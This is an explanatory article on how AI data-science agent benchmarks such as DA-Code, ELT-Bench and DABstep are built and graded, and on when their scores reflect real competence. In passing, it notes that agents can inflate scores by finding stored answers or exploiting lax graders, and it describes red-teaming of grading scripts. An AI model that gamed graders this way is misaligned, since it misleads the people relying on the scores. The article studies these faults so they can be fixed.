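# Do Benchmark Scores Measure the Competence of AI Data-Science Agents?

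## How data-science agents are tested and graded

A data-science agent is a language model, with surrounding software, that works over many steps to inspect data files, write and run code, and deliver an analysis. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. If the best agent scores 30% on a benchmark, it may have completed three in ten tasks and failed the rest, but the score could also mean something else, depending on what the tasks were and how a program graded them. Someone deciding whether to give that agent a folder of sales records therefore can't tell from the score alone what it can do with them.

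The number is close to a real one. *DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported 30.5% for GPT-4, the best of the seven language models tested on its 500 data-science tasks. That figure is long out of date as a description of AI today. In *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (November 2026), the software vendor Plotly reported that no model earned an A on its own 43-item exam until July 2026, and that four now pass every item. But researchers still run new agents on DA-Code, and newer benchmarks share most of its design, so it is a good example of how such a percentage is produced.

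### The parts of a task

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a data agent as a system that acts on data, looks at the result and chooses its next action accordingly, until it has produced a cleaned dataset, a chart, a report or a trained model. This definition excludes systems that write code once without seeing what happens when it runs. It also excludes older AutoML tools, which choose and tune a predictive model automatically but are mostly designed for data that has already been cleaned. If a file contains dates in two formats, a data agent has to notice this and deal with it. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, makes this possible by running the model's code, feeding back the output, keeping a record of earlier steps and starting the next round.

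A benchmark task for such an agent has four parts:

- The **instruction** states the job in ordinary language.
- The **data and environment** are the files the agent receives and the computer on which it works with them.
- The **reference answer** is the stored output that counts as correct. Many papers call it the gold answer or the ground truth.
- The **grading script** is a program that compares the agent's output with the reference answer, or measures it with a metric such as prediction accuracy, and returns a score.

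This is execution-based grading. A program checks what the agent's work produced, and nobody has to read the code or the reasoning behind it.

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a task formally in nearly the same way, as a quintuple (δ, D, y, S, eval), where δ is the description, D the dataset, y a program that solves the task, S the set of skills that y requires, and eval a function that scores the agent's output between 0 and 1. It records the skills so that failures can be diagnosed. The reference answer is in effect the output of y.

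For example, one of DA-Code's statistics tasks uses annual rainfall at the Sheffield weather station. The agent must resample the yearly totals 10,000 times and compute the variance of each resample, which gives 10,000 bootstrap replicates. It must then sort these into 50 bins and save the centre and probability density of each bin to a file called result.csv. The instruction also specifies the unit, square centimetres, and the seed of the random number generator, so that a second analyst can reproduce the draws. Most of the nine files in the folder are irrelevant, such as those on finch beaks, frog tongues and baseball. The rainfall file has no header row, separates its columns with spaces and opens with several lines that are not data. None of this is in the instruction, so the agent has to inspect the file to find it out. When the agent stops, the script compares its result.csv with the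 stored version.

### How DA-Code's tasks came about

DA-Code has 500 tasks, of which 100 are data wrangling (loading, cleaning and merging raw files), 100 are machine learning, and 300 are exploratory data analysis, which includes statistics, charts, database queries and fairly open questions about what a dataset shows. Tasks come with an average of 5.7 files. The reference solutions average 85 lines of code, compared with 3.6 in DS-1000, an older collection of data-science coding problems.

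Huang and colleagues wanted tasks in which the agent has to work out what to do, rather than translate a precise request into code. They recruited ten annotators with data-analysis experience, who collected real datasets from GitHub, the competition site Kaggle and elsewhere on the web, looking for ones that came with working code. For most tasks, the annotators then rewrote the explicit instructions behind that code as a short, abstract description.

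A data-wrangling task about trip records shows the effect most clearly. The agent receives a one-sentence instruction to transform the files in the data folder according to the predefined database information and load them into the database. The paper also prints a long version with eight steps. An analyst following it would review the five tables in the database schema, check which files exist, derive minutes and hours from the trip duration because the raw data lack them, convert the rain and snow columns to another type, merge five months of records, look for missing columns, split the merged table to fit the schema, and write the statements that insert the data. The agent sees none of these steps in the standard setting. GPT-4 did better when it received them. The annotators also included the kinds of documents a real project would have, such as a schema description or a data standard,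 and left the clutter in place.

The annotators then cross-checked the tasks for sensible design, a working environment and robust grading. They also red-teamed the grading scripts by looking for wrong work that the scripts would pass and correct work that they would fail. This step, which Huang and colleagues describe in two sentences, did not catch every faulty task.

### The loop

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated Linux environment with Python, SQL and database engines installed. Huang and colleagues describe a run as three operations that repeat. Write *m* for the agent's memory, *s* for the state of the sandbox, *a* for an action and *o* for an observation, with a prime for the next value of each:

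(*a*′, code′) = *f*(*m*, *s*)

(*o*′, *s*′) = *g*(*a*′, code′, *s*)

*m*′ = *h*(*m* ∪ {(*a*′, code′, *o*′)})

The function *f* is the agent, which chooses an action and writes code. The function *g* is the sandbox, which runs the code, changes state and returns an observation. The observation may be printed output, an error message, a note that the code ran without output, or a timeout notice. The function *h* adds the step to the memory and drops the oldest entry once the memory is full.

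DA-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, gives the model four actions: run a shell command, write and run a Python file, run an SQL query, or terminate and name the result. The model can take at most 20 steps, with a limit of 300 seconds per action, and its memory holds up to 15 earlier steps. GPT-4 took 7.3 steps on average. Most runs began with opening files and then moved on to code, and those of the stronger models usually ended with debugging.

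The scaffold, the software surrounding the model, has a large effect on the score. On a random sample of 100 tasks, GPT-4 scored 31.5 with DA-Agent, 26.2 with OpenDevin, 18.6 with AutoGen and 6.7 with X-Agent. The researchers built DA-Agent for this environment, so its lead is not surprising, and X-Agent produced a result on only 38.7% of the tasks. Still, the same model's score was nearly four fifths lower with X-Agent than with DA-Agent, so a statement such as "GPT-4 scores 30%" is incomplete unless it names the scaffold.

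### Three scoring rules

DA-Code has a separate rule for each kind of output.

For a table, the script extracts the columns that the task specifies and gives a score of 1 if they exactly match the reference columns and 0 otherwise. Databases are scored the same way, as are text answers after a script parses them into a structured format.

Charts are harder to grade because two images can show the same thing and differ in every pixel. Huang and colleagues therefore ignore the image and run a script inside the agent's plotting code that extracts the numbers behind the chart and its settings, such as the title, colours, axis labels and legend. The score is 1 if both the numbers and the settings match the reference, and 0 otherwise. The script compares only the settings named in the instruction. If the instruction doesn't specify the order or scale of the data, the script sorts or rescales the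 numbers before comparing them.

Machine-learning tasks have no single right answer. The agent might have to predict which customers will leave a bank, and its predictions are better or worse by some metric. The metrics differ from task to task and run on different scales, so the script converts each result as follows:

score = min(1, max(0, (*s* − baseline) / (best − baseline)))

Here *s* is the agent's result on the task's metric. If the baseline is 0.70, the best known result is 0.90 and the agent reaches 0.80, its score is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5. An agent at 0.68 would get −0.1, which the formula raises to 0, and one at 0.93 would get 1.15, which it lowers to 1. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better. If the baseline error is 10, the best known error is 6 and the agent's error is 8, the score is (8 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.5.

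The two bounds affect the score as much as the agent's own result does. For "best", the designers used the top known solutions or the top competition entry. For the baseline, they guessed classes in proportion to their frequency, predicted the mean every time, or clustered at random. For competition tasks, they instead used the 80th-percentile competition result, a much higher baseline that requires an agent to beat many human competitors to score above zero. The published total averages these fractional scores with the zeros and ones from tables and charts.

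### How other benchmarks differ

Exact matching is strict, and other designers have loosened it in different ways. For *DABstep*, Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) built over 450 questions from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen, each with one short answer. They produced these from 95 core questions by changing months, merchants or thresholds, partly to make lucky guesses less likely. Their grading script removes formatting before comparing answers, so an answer with a currency sign and two decimal places can match a bare number. It also tolerates tiny numerical differences, usually ignores list order, and uses fuzzy matching for strings that differ slightly.

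*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit. Its 104 questions come from published studies and reports and draw on about 1,700 raw files. Two annotators who had not designed a given task independently rebuilt its solution, and the wording was revised where their interpretations differed. Counts must be exact, but a quantity that can reasonably be approximated scores 1 / (1 + *e*), where *e* is the error relative to the reference. If the reference is 200, an answer of 250 has a relative error of 0.25 and scores 0.8, while an answer of 2,000 still scores 0.1. Exact matching would give both answers 0.

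In some benchmarks the agent delivers a working system or a program instead of an answer. *ELT-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks in which the agent builds a data pipeline that extracts data from databases, web services and files, loads them into a warehouse, and transforms them into specified tables known as data models. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a later audit, describes *ELT-Bench*'s two success rates, one for loading the source data and one for producing data models whose columns match the reference. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 102 tasks adapted from 44 peer-reviewed papers, and for each one the agent must write a complete Python program. The graders run the program and apply a task-specific test. For example, a model that predicts drug toxicity passes if it reaches 0.77 on a standard measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones.

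Several of these graders use a language model as well as scripts. When the output in ScienceAgentBench is a figure, GPT-4o compares it with the reference figure three times, and the average score determines the result. KramaBench has a language model check whether a loosely worded answer is a paraphrase of the reference. *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to check whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one for all 466 of its analysis questions, which come from a competition in spreadsheet modelling. It scores its 74 prediction tasks with a formula like DA-Code's, but without the cap at 1.

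*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with people by entering the agents in 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent's predictions earn a bronze, silver or gold medal if they would have ranked high enough on the human leaderboard. The cutoffs depend on the number of teams, so bronze requires a place in the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams and in the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more.

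| Benchmark | What the agent must deliver | How the grading works | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DABstep | A number, a few words or a list, drawn from payments data and manuals | A script compares it with one stored answer, allowing for format and rounding | Egg and colleagues |
| KramaBench | An answer computed from a large collection of raw files | The rule depends on the type of answer; some types earn partial credit | Lai and colleagues |
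| ELT-Bench | A pipeline that fills a data warehouse and builds specified tables | One success rate for loading the data, another for matching the data models | *ELT-Bench-Verified* |
| ScienceAgentBench | A self-contained Python program | The program runs and faces a test written for its task; GPT-4o scores figures | Chen and colleagues |
| DSBench | An answer to a spreadsheet question, or a file of predictions | A language model compares meanings; a formula places predictions relative to a baseline and the best result | Jing and colleagues |
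| MLE-bench | A file of predictions for a Kaggle competition | The competition's metric, then medal thresholds from the human leaderboard | Chan and colleagues |
| AgenticDataBench | A table, predictions, structured text, a chart or plain text | One of five scoring modes, with tolerances for numbers | Sun and colleagues |

### Why designers prefer a script

The obvious alternative, having a person read and judge the agent's work as a manager or teacher would, takes a lot of labour for a benchmark. Chan and colleagues ran one combination of model and scaffold 36 times on each of their 75 competitions, so a single row of results required 2,700 attempts. Graders can't read that many, but a script can score them with little effort. Most of the labour then goes into building the tasks. Sun and colleagues spent more than 1,560 person-hours on 344 tasks, but once those exist, grading each further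 agent takes little work.

Egg and colleagues decided against having a language model do the reading instead, because such judges have known biases and add costs. They restricted DABstep to questions with a verifiable answer, so that a script could do the scoring and give the same submission the same result every time. Huang and colleagues had similar reasons for their chart rule. They judged that models that score images are inaccurate and expensive, and that assessing a chart from the logic of its code is less accurate than running the code.

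A grading script also gives the same score whether an agent reaches the answer in SQL or Python, with elegant code or a clumsy loop. Chen and colleagues did measure how closely each agent's program resembled the human-written one, but they gave every program that passed its test the maximum resemblance score. That seems right, because two competent analysts seldom write the same code, and a benchmark that rewarded likeness to one of them would penalise the other for no good reason.

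Grading by script has limits, which the designers acknowledge. Egg and colleagues left out reports, narrative summaries and other free-form work, though they say much valuable analysis takes that form. Chen and colleagues observe that an agent will score too low if it gets every step right but the output format wrong, and they wrote step-by-step rubrics for human graders to use alongside the tests. There is still a strong case for using scripts to compare agents, since every agent faces the same check. Whether passing that check shows competence depends on the task and the script.

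### Who relies on the scores

Researchers use benchmark scores to compare data-science agents. *Fail Loudly* (September 2026) introduces a new data-analysis agent and compares it with six existing ones on KramaBench, DA-Code and DABstep. All seven run on the same language model so that differences in score come from the scaffolds. AI companies can also use the scores in safety work. Chan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed MLE-bench as a measure of autonomy for the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to track dangerous capabilities in their models.

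On September 10, 2026, OpenAI launched a Data agent inside its ChatGPT Work product. The agent connects to a company's data warehouses, files and dashboards, investigates what has changed and reports its findings. Kerner (2026), in the VentureBeat article *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, pointed out that OpenAI had published no accuracy figure for the agent, although most vendors of such products lead with one. An OpenAI manager told him that the company compares the agent's results with those of its internal data tools, but gave no number. Databricks, a rival, published figures the same week: its retrieval system matched the answer quality of three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and answered in 5.8 seconds on average, more than twice as fast. A customer can't infer from these retrieval figures how often the system would get a multi-step analysis like those in DA-Code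 right.

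## What must hold for a score to measure competence

Whether a benchmark score would help that customer depends partly on what they want to know. "Competent" may mean that an agent can do a task at its best, does it dependably, or is useful to someone who works with it. The usual benchmark total, an average over single attempts, doesn't establish any of these.

### Three meanings of competence

Two agents that both score 30% can differ in how reliably they solve each task. Suppose agent A always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the others, while agent B has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each agent gets ten attempts at every task and needs only one success, A still scores 30% but B scores about 97%. If a task counts only when three attempts out of three succeed, A again scores 30% but B scores under 3%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*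 explains the usual names for these measures, which are pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do. Pass@k matters to a developer who can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to a finance team that reruns the same revenue report every Monday.

Real agents have some of B's inconsistency. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again. Their consistency measure for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the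 measure means little without the success rate. Neither benchmark tests data science, where agents may be more or less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

Usefulness to a person is harder to test, because the person contributes too. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day competition in which 29 teams, free to use any AI tools, worked on 17 prediction challenges from industries such as insurance and healthcare. The researchers later ran three coding agents, all using the model Claude Opus 4.7, on the same challenges without human help. The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. On a scale where 1 means first place in every challenge, the best agent scored 0.51, the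 median team 0.16 and the winning team 0.86.

Luo and colleagues' design can't establish their conclusion that people and AI together outperform either alone. No group of people worked without AI. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions for each. The researchers also designed the synthetic data so that generic methods would do poorly. The competition gives some evidence that an agent's solo score can understate what a skilled person can achieve with it. Several teams began with fully autonomous agents but switched to directing the agent themselves, and one reported better solutions as a result.

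### Getting the same mark and getting the right mark

In measurement theory, a grading method is reliable if the same work always gets the same mark, and valid if the mark reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. (Rabanser and colleagues instead use "reliability" for the dependability of the agent.) Suppose a benchmark's designers typed 412 as the reference answer to a question whose true answer is 421. The grading script will reject 421 every time, so its marking is reliable but not valid for this task.

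*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawn up after a review of 17 widely used benchmarks. The checklist divides validity into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent succeeded at the task. If both hold, ability, success and a passing mark always occur together, so each is evidence of the others.

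Both conditions can fail in ways that make a score too low or too high. A task may be impossible even for a capable agent, or it may contain a shortcut that lets an incapable one pass. A grader may reject good work or accept bad work. On the airline tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, for example, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because some requests were meant to be refused and the grader checked only that the database was unchanged. On the browser tasks of OSWorld, which tests computer use, websites had changed since the benchmark's release and the grader no longer recognised correct actions, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by the checklist's creators, describes a grader that accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the answer was 63 minutes.

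Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. These counts don't give a failure rate for data-science benchmarks, because only one of the ten, the Kaggle competition collection MLE-bench, was devoted to building predictive models. The next closest tested writing database queries. The designers of a benchmark described in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) have since applied the checklist to their own work and reported the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

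The definition of task validity does not account for chance. Agent B in the example above can, in some sense, solve every task, yet it fails most of them on a single try. The "if and only if" in the definition makes sense only once we specify which kind of competence the task targets.

### Four premises

The line between a faulty task and a faulty grader isn't always clear either. The do-nothing agent passed because of how the designers wrote the tasks and also because of what the grader checked. For someone reading a score, it is more useful to know which way the fault moves it. The inference from a score to competence then needs four premises:

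1. Correct work passes.
2. A pass requires sound analysis of the data.
3. The task setting tests the ability that the conclusion names.
4. The total represents the separate results fairly and still applies to the agents in question.

If correct work sometimes fails, the score is too low. An agent might compute the right rainfall distribution and lose the mark because it rounded to four decimals where the reference has six. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a failure may also come from an ambiguous task or broken test software. A wrong answer key also makes an agent that is right and confident look overconfident. An earlier audit had found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks. Without them, accuracy was higher and the agents' stated confidence matched their results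 better.

If an agent can pass without sound analysis, its score will overstate its competence. For example, an agent asked which merchant pays the highest average fee might rank merchants by total fees instead. It will still pass if the same merchant tops both lists. An agent can also inflate its score by guessing, finding the stored answer or exploiting a lax grader.

A benchmark's setting can make its score too low or too high, depending on the kind of work the score is used to predict. In DA-Code's trip-records task, the agent has to plan the work itself. GPT-4 did better when it was given a plan, so a failure on this task is only weak evidence that an agent can't carry out a plan supplied by an analyst. The score is therefore probably too low for a buyer who wants an assistant. But a score from a benchmark with tidy files and precise questions would be too high for work in a company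 where people disagree about what counts as a customer.

The total score can also overstate or understate an agent's competence. Exploratory analysis makes up 300 of DA-Code's 500 tasks. An agent that solved half of those and a tenth of the others would score 34%, but if the three categories counted equally, it would score 23%. Either weighting can be informative, depending on the work someone has in mind. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time and the grader among the things that can change agents' rankings. A score also applies only to the agent that was tested, so an old score can be far too low for newer agents.

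### How grading errors change a score

For the premises about correct and unsound work, a little algebra shows how large the error is. Suppose that every piece of work is either correct or incorrect, and that the grader either passes or fails it. Let *c* be the true share of correct work. Let β be the false-failure rate, the share of correct work that the grader fails, and α the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect work that it passes. "Correct" here has to mean soundly done, so that a lucky answer counts as a false pass. The score *s* is then

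*s* = *c*(1 − β) + (1 − *c*)α

The first term is correct work that passes and the second is incorrect work that passes. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*s* − α) / (1 − α − β)

provided that α and β add up to less than 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, credit the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to grading by language models, but the algebra is the same for a script.

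Suppose an agent scores 0.30 and an audit finds that the grader fails a quarter of all correct work, so β = 0.25. If the grader never passes incorrect work, *c* = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Out of 100 tasks, the agent did 40 correctly and the grader failed ten of those. If the grader also passes a tenth of incorrect work, so α = 0.10, then *c* = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.65, or about 0.31. In that case the grader failed about eight correct results and passed about seven incorrect ones, so the errors nearly cancel and the published score is close to *c*.

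| False-failure rate β | False-pass rate α | True share correct when the score is 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |

Auditing only one kind of grading error can't establish how far off a score is. If a grader rejects 25% of correct work (β = 0.25), a score of 0.30 is compatible with anything from 40% correct work to none, depending on the share of incorrect work it accepts (α). Auditors who reread only the work the grader rejected, looking for correct work, learn nothing about α.

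Estimating β also requires the right denominator. In the case where the true share is 0.40, the agent has 70 failures, ten of which are really correct. An auditor who reads all 70 will report that 14% of the failures were mistaken. But β is 25%, which is the same ten errors as a share of the 40 correct results. Putting 0.14 into the formula would give the wrong answer.

The size and even the direction of the error also depend on the agent. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true share of correct work is α / (α + β), which is about 0.29 for α = 0.10 and β = 0.25. Below this share the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. At these rates, an agent that did 90% of the work correctly would score only 68.5%. A grader that looked accurate when the best agents solved three tasks in ten can therefore become badly misleading as agents improve, although the grader itself hasn't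 changed. A perfect agent would average only 75%. If an agent averages 80%, the grader must be failing less than a quarter of that agent's correct work, so the old estimate of β doesn't apply to it.

Comparisons between agents are more reliable than individual scores. If two agents face the same error rates, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β, here 0.65, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.5 and the order stays the same. But the rates may well differ. A strict grading script will reject more correct work from an agent that formats its answers carelessly than from one that formats them carefully. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that one set of measured error rates can be reused for several models only if the grader treats their work alike. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is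 poor. If α and β were both 0.40, the correction would divide by 0.20, and a one-point error in the score would become a five-point error in the estimate.

To estimate the rates, a person has to mark a sample of the work independently. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the false-pass rate is 0.3 and the false-failure rate is 0.1, about 200 marked items are needed to narrow the interval around the corrected score to a tenth. The formula also needs adapting for tasks that give partial credit, as some do in KramaBench and DA-Code.

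### Scripts and language models as graders

A grading script needs something definite to compare. *DSAEval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 641 data-science problems, argues that real problems are open-ended and often have no single standard solution, and that the result is usually a report combining numbers, charts, choices of method and interpretation. Two language models therefore score the reasoning, the code and the final result, with instructions to accept valid approaches that differ from the reference.

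To check these graders, three doctoral students scored all 641 outputs of one agent. The designers had tried three language models as graders and dropped one, whose average squared error against the students' consensus was about five times that of the others. The average score from the remaining two had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus. That is good agreement, but the designers used the same outputs to choose the graders and to test them, and the students scored only one of the 13 agents. Across all 13, the two graders' scores for the same output differed by one point on average, on a scale where the best agent averaged 8.2. Their rankings of the agents nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.95. The score for a single output therefore depends considerably on which model grades it, but much of the difference averages out over hundreds of outputs.

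A language model grader may also give the same work a different mark the next time. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studied this on programming tasks at Meta. Up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs, but some of those flips probably reflect different work by the agent, which ran three times in each setting. Rerunning the same grader is a more direct test, and its agreement with itself was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When two verdicts on the same work differ, at least one is wrong, so unreliable grading limits the validity of the scores.

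Switching to a grader from another company raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the ranking of the agents unchanged. The formula predicts roughly this result if the graders have different error rates but each grader's rates are the same for every agent. An agent's score, such as a 60% pass rate, therefore depends on the choice of grader, though its rank among other agents may not.

A correct ranking is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. As a control, Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. It put all five pairs of models they compared in the expected order, presumably because better models also write more convincing accounts. But it passed 90% to 96% of each model's work, while the real grader passed 64% to 73%. Experts separately reviewed 58 of the real grader's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong.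 In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed work on tasks whose descriptions left out details it required. The sample is small and the experts could see the grader's reasoning, but errors in this direction would make scores too low.

Scripts give the same answer the same verdict every time, but *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) explains why this consistency is not a reason to trust them. A script that searches for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Measures of agreement between graders can't reveal this fault, because the script is the only grader and its verdicts never vary.

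This is right, and it applies beyond word searches. DA-Code's exact comparison of tables would reject the Madrid answer, but it would enforce a wrong reference table just as consistently. The validity of a script's grading can still be measured in Caban's model, although he calls it "not a well-defined quantity" there for benchmarks graded by script. The model measures validity by a grader's agreement with an independent reference, and a person who marks the same work as the script provides one. Caban's own procedure calls for such a study when the grader is a script, and he cites one by Gurram. In it, a script that searched for substrings was perfectly consistent but agreed with human annotators at only 0.05, barely better than chance, while a small language model reached 0.57 and two people agreed with each other at 0.84. Caban gives no formula for whether the script's rule is correct,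 but α and β measure this.

Caban's proposal for combining the layers of a benchmark is less helpful. He multiplies validity figures for the tasks, the simulated users and the grading to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole benchmark, and presents this as a heuristic rather than a theorem. The product can't show whether a score is too high or too low, or whether two errors have cancelled out. One input also appears to be wrong. Caban uses a 41% change in leaderboard positions for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives that figure for another version, SWE-bench Lite, and 24% for Verified.

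Under the checklist from Zhu and colleagues, designers who use a language model as grader should give evidence that it is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people. For scripts that match answers, the checklist covers formats, equivalent wordings and guessing, but not a comparison with human verdicts on agents' actual work. There is good reason to include that comparison too, because a sample with both passes and failures would give estimates of both α and β.

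## Correct work marked wrong

The best-documented comparison of this kind for data agents is *ELT-Bench-Verified*, a March 2026 audit of ELT-Bench. It directly tested the first premise, that correct work passes, and found it false. The original grading had rejected about three in ten of the tables that one agent built correctly. The auditors learned much less about wrong work that passed, because they looked for faults almost only in work that had failed.

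In each of ELT-Bench's 100 pipeline tasks, the agent loads data into a warehouse and then writes queries that transform it into data models. There are 203 data models in total. According to *ELT-Bench*, loading succeeds if every table in the warehouse has as many rows as its source. A data model passes if it has the right number of rows and contains every reference column with all values matching. Extra columns don't affect the result, but one missing or incorrect reference column fails the whole data model.

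The designers took some care over the reference answers. They drew 78 of their databases from Bird, a collection of database questions. An earlier study had found noise levels of up to 49% in Bird, so the designers checked the queries they reused and corrected the errors they found. They also ran about ten test queries on each data model and revised the reference until the output met their expectations. Each task took three to five hours of work, but the reference answers still contained enough errors to change the benchmark's results considerably.

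### Model progress and benchmark repair

In the original evaluation, the scaffold SWE-Agent with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet loaded the data in 37% of tasks and built two of 203 data models (1%). The auditors kept SWE-Agent and the grading rules and changed only the language model, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent then loaded the data in 96% of tasks and built 46 data models (22.66%). After the auditors repaired the benchmark and graded again, 66 data models passed (32.51%).

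Of the two gains, only the rise from 46 to 66 is evidence that correct work was marked wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* also presents the gain from the new model as a reason why the original evaluation underestimated agents, but that gain is no reason to doubt the old score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-Agent may really have been unable to build more than a handful of the tables.

That rise is also the better measured of the two. The auditors ran each agent only once, because one SWE-Agent run over the 100 tasks took more than two days and cost $343. They applied the repaired grading to output they already had, so luck in rerunning the agent can't have contributed to the rise. The comparison of models rests on single runs, and results on ELT-Bench vary a lot between runs. Another scaffold, Spider-Agent, running GPT-4o, loaded the data in 15% of tasks on one attempt. Over five attempts, it loaded the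 data at least once in 57% of tasks, but there was no task in which it succeeded all five times. Even so, none of the five attempts produced a correct data model, so chance is a poor explanation for a rise from two to 46.

The starting point of 1% exaggerates the progress, though. *ELT-Bench* also reports a run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another scaffold, OpenHands, which loaded the data in 73% of tasks and built 11.3% of the data models. Part of the improvement in SWE-Agent's score therefore reflects how badly that scaffold suited the older model. Failures to load data explain little of the gap between the two SWE-Agent runs. In the older run, the data had loaded for only 63 of the 203 data models, and the model built two of those 63, or 3%. In the newer run, the data had loaded for 194, and the model built 46 of them, or 24%.

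Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since been overtaken too. Snowflake reports that its own coding agent with Claude Opus 5 solves 73.8% of tasks on the first attempt, and 64.1% on all three attempts, on data-eng-bench, a separate set of data-engineering tasks. The difference between 32.51% and 73.8% does not measure progress, because the tasks are different and Snowflake sells the agent. Still, Snowflake's result suggests that the repaired score no longer describes the best agents.

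### How the auditors worked

In nine of the 96 tasks with loaded data, the newer model's transformations passed completely. In six others, the agent stopped too early and left tables missing. The auditors examined the remaining 81 tasks, in which at least one output column did not match the reference. These tasks contained 660 mismatched columns in 136 data models.

For each of the 81 tasks, the auditors put together a folder with the instructions, the source tables, the reference tables, and the agent's queries and results. They then asked a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, to use the folder to explain each mismatched column and write a query that reproduced the reference values exactly. The model tried different readings of the instructions, ran each query on the source data, and compared the result with the reference row by row. For 630 of the 660 columns, it found a query that matched every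 row.

This is a good way to locate a mistake. If an agent used an inner join, which drops customers who have no orders, and the column matches perfectly once the query keeps those customers, then the join caused the mismatch. But a matching query shows only how someone could have produced the reference values. The values may still be wrong, or the instructions may never have asked for them. A person has to judge that, so a data engineer read all the reports and assigned each column to one of 14 categories, six for errors by the agent and eight for faults in the benchmark. The engineer found no report whose main diagnosis needed correcting.

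To see whether other people would classify the columns in the same way, the auditors gave a random 50 of them to three independent annotators. On the basic question of whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, the annotators agreed 94.7% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since anyone who blames the agent for most columns will often agree with someone else who does. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

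κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the annotators had chosen at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.644, so κ = (0.947 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.85. For the exact choice among 14 categories, the annotators agreed 79.3% of the time and kappa was 0.755.

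These values are high, but the annotators worked from reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Their agreement shows that people reading the same report reach the same conclusion. If a report missed the real cause of a mismatch, all three would probably have made the same mistake.

### What caused the mismatches

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share | What the auditors did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
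| Error by the agent | 442 | 67.0% | Let the failure stand |
| Rigid grading | 156 | 23.6% | Changed the script to accept equivalent output |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% | Left the task as it was |
| Wrong reference values | 30 | 4.5% | Removed the columns |

The agent caused two thirds of the mismatches. Flawed query logic accounts for 221 of these mismatched columns and wrong joins for 157, together 86% of the agent's errors. When asked for the film with the highest replacement cost, for example, agents often sorted the films and took the first row, although several films shared the maximum. Some searched for "USA" in a table that spelled out "United States", a mistake an analyst would have avoided by looking at the data first.

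The second group consists of false failures, which the auditors call "evaluation false positives" because the script detects an error where there is none. Most of the listed causes concern how results are represented, such as the format of a percentage, the order of rows or the way a table shows a missing value. The auditors also include duplicated rows in the reference table, although these are a fault in the reference rather than the script.

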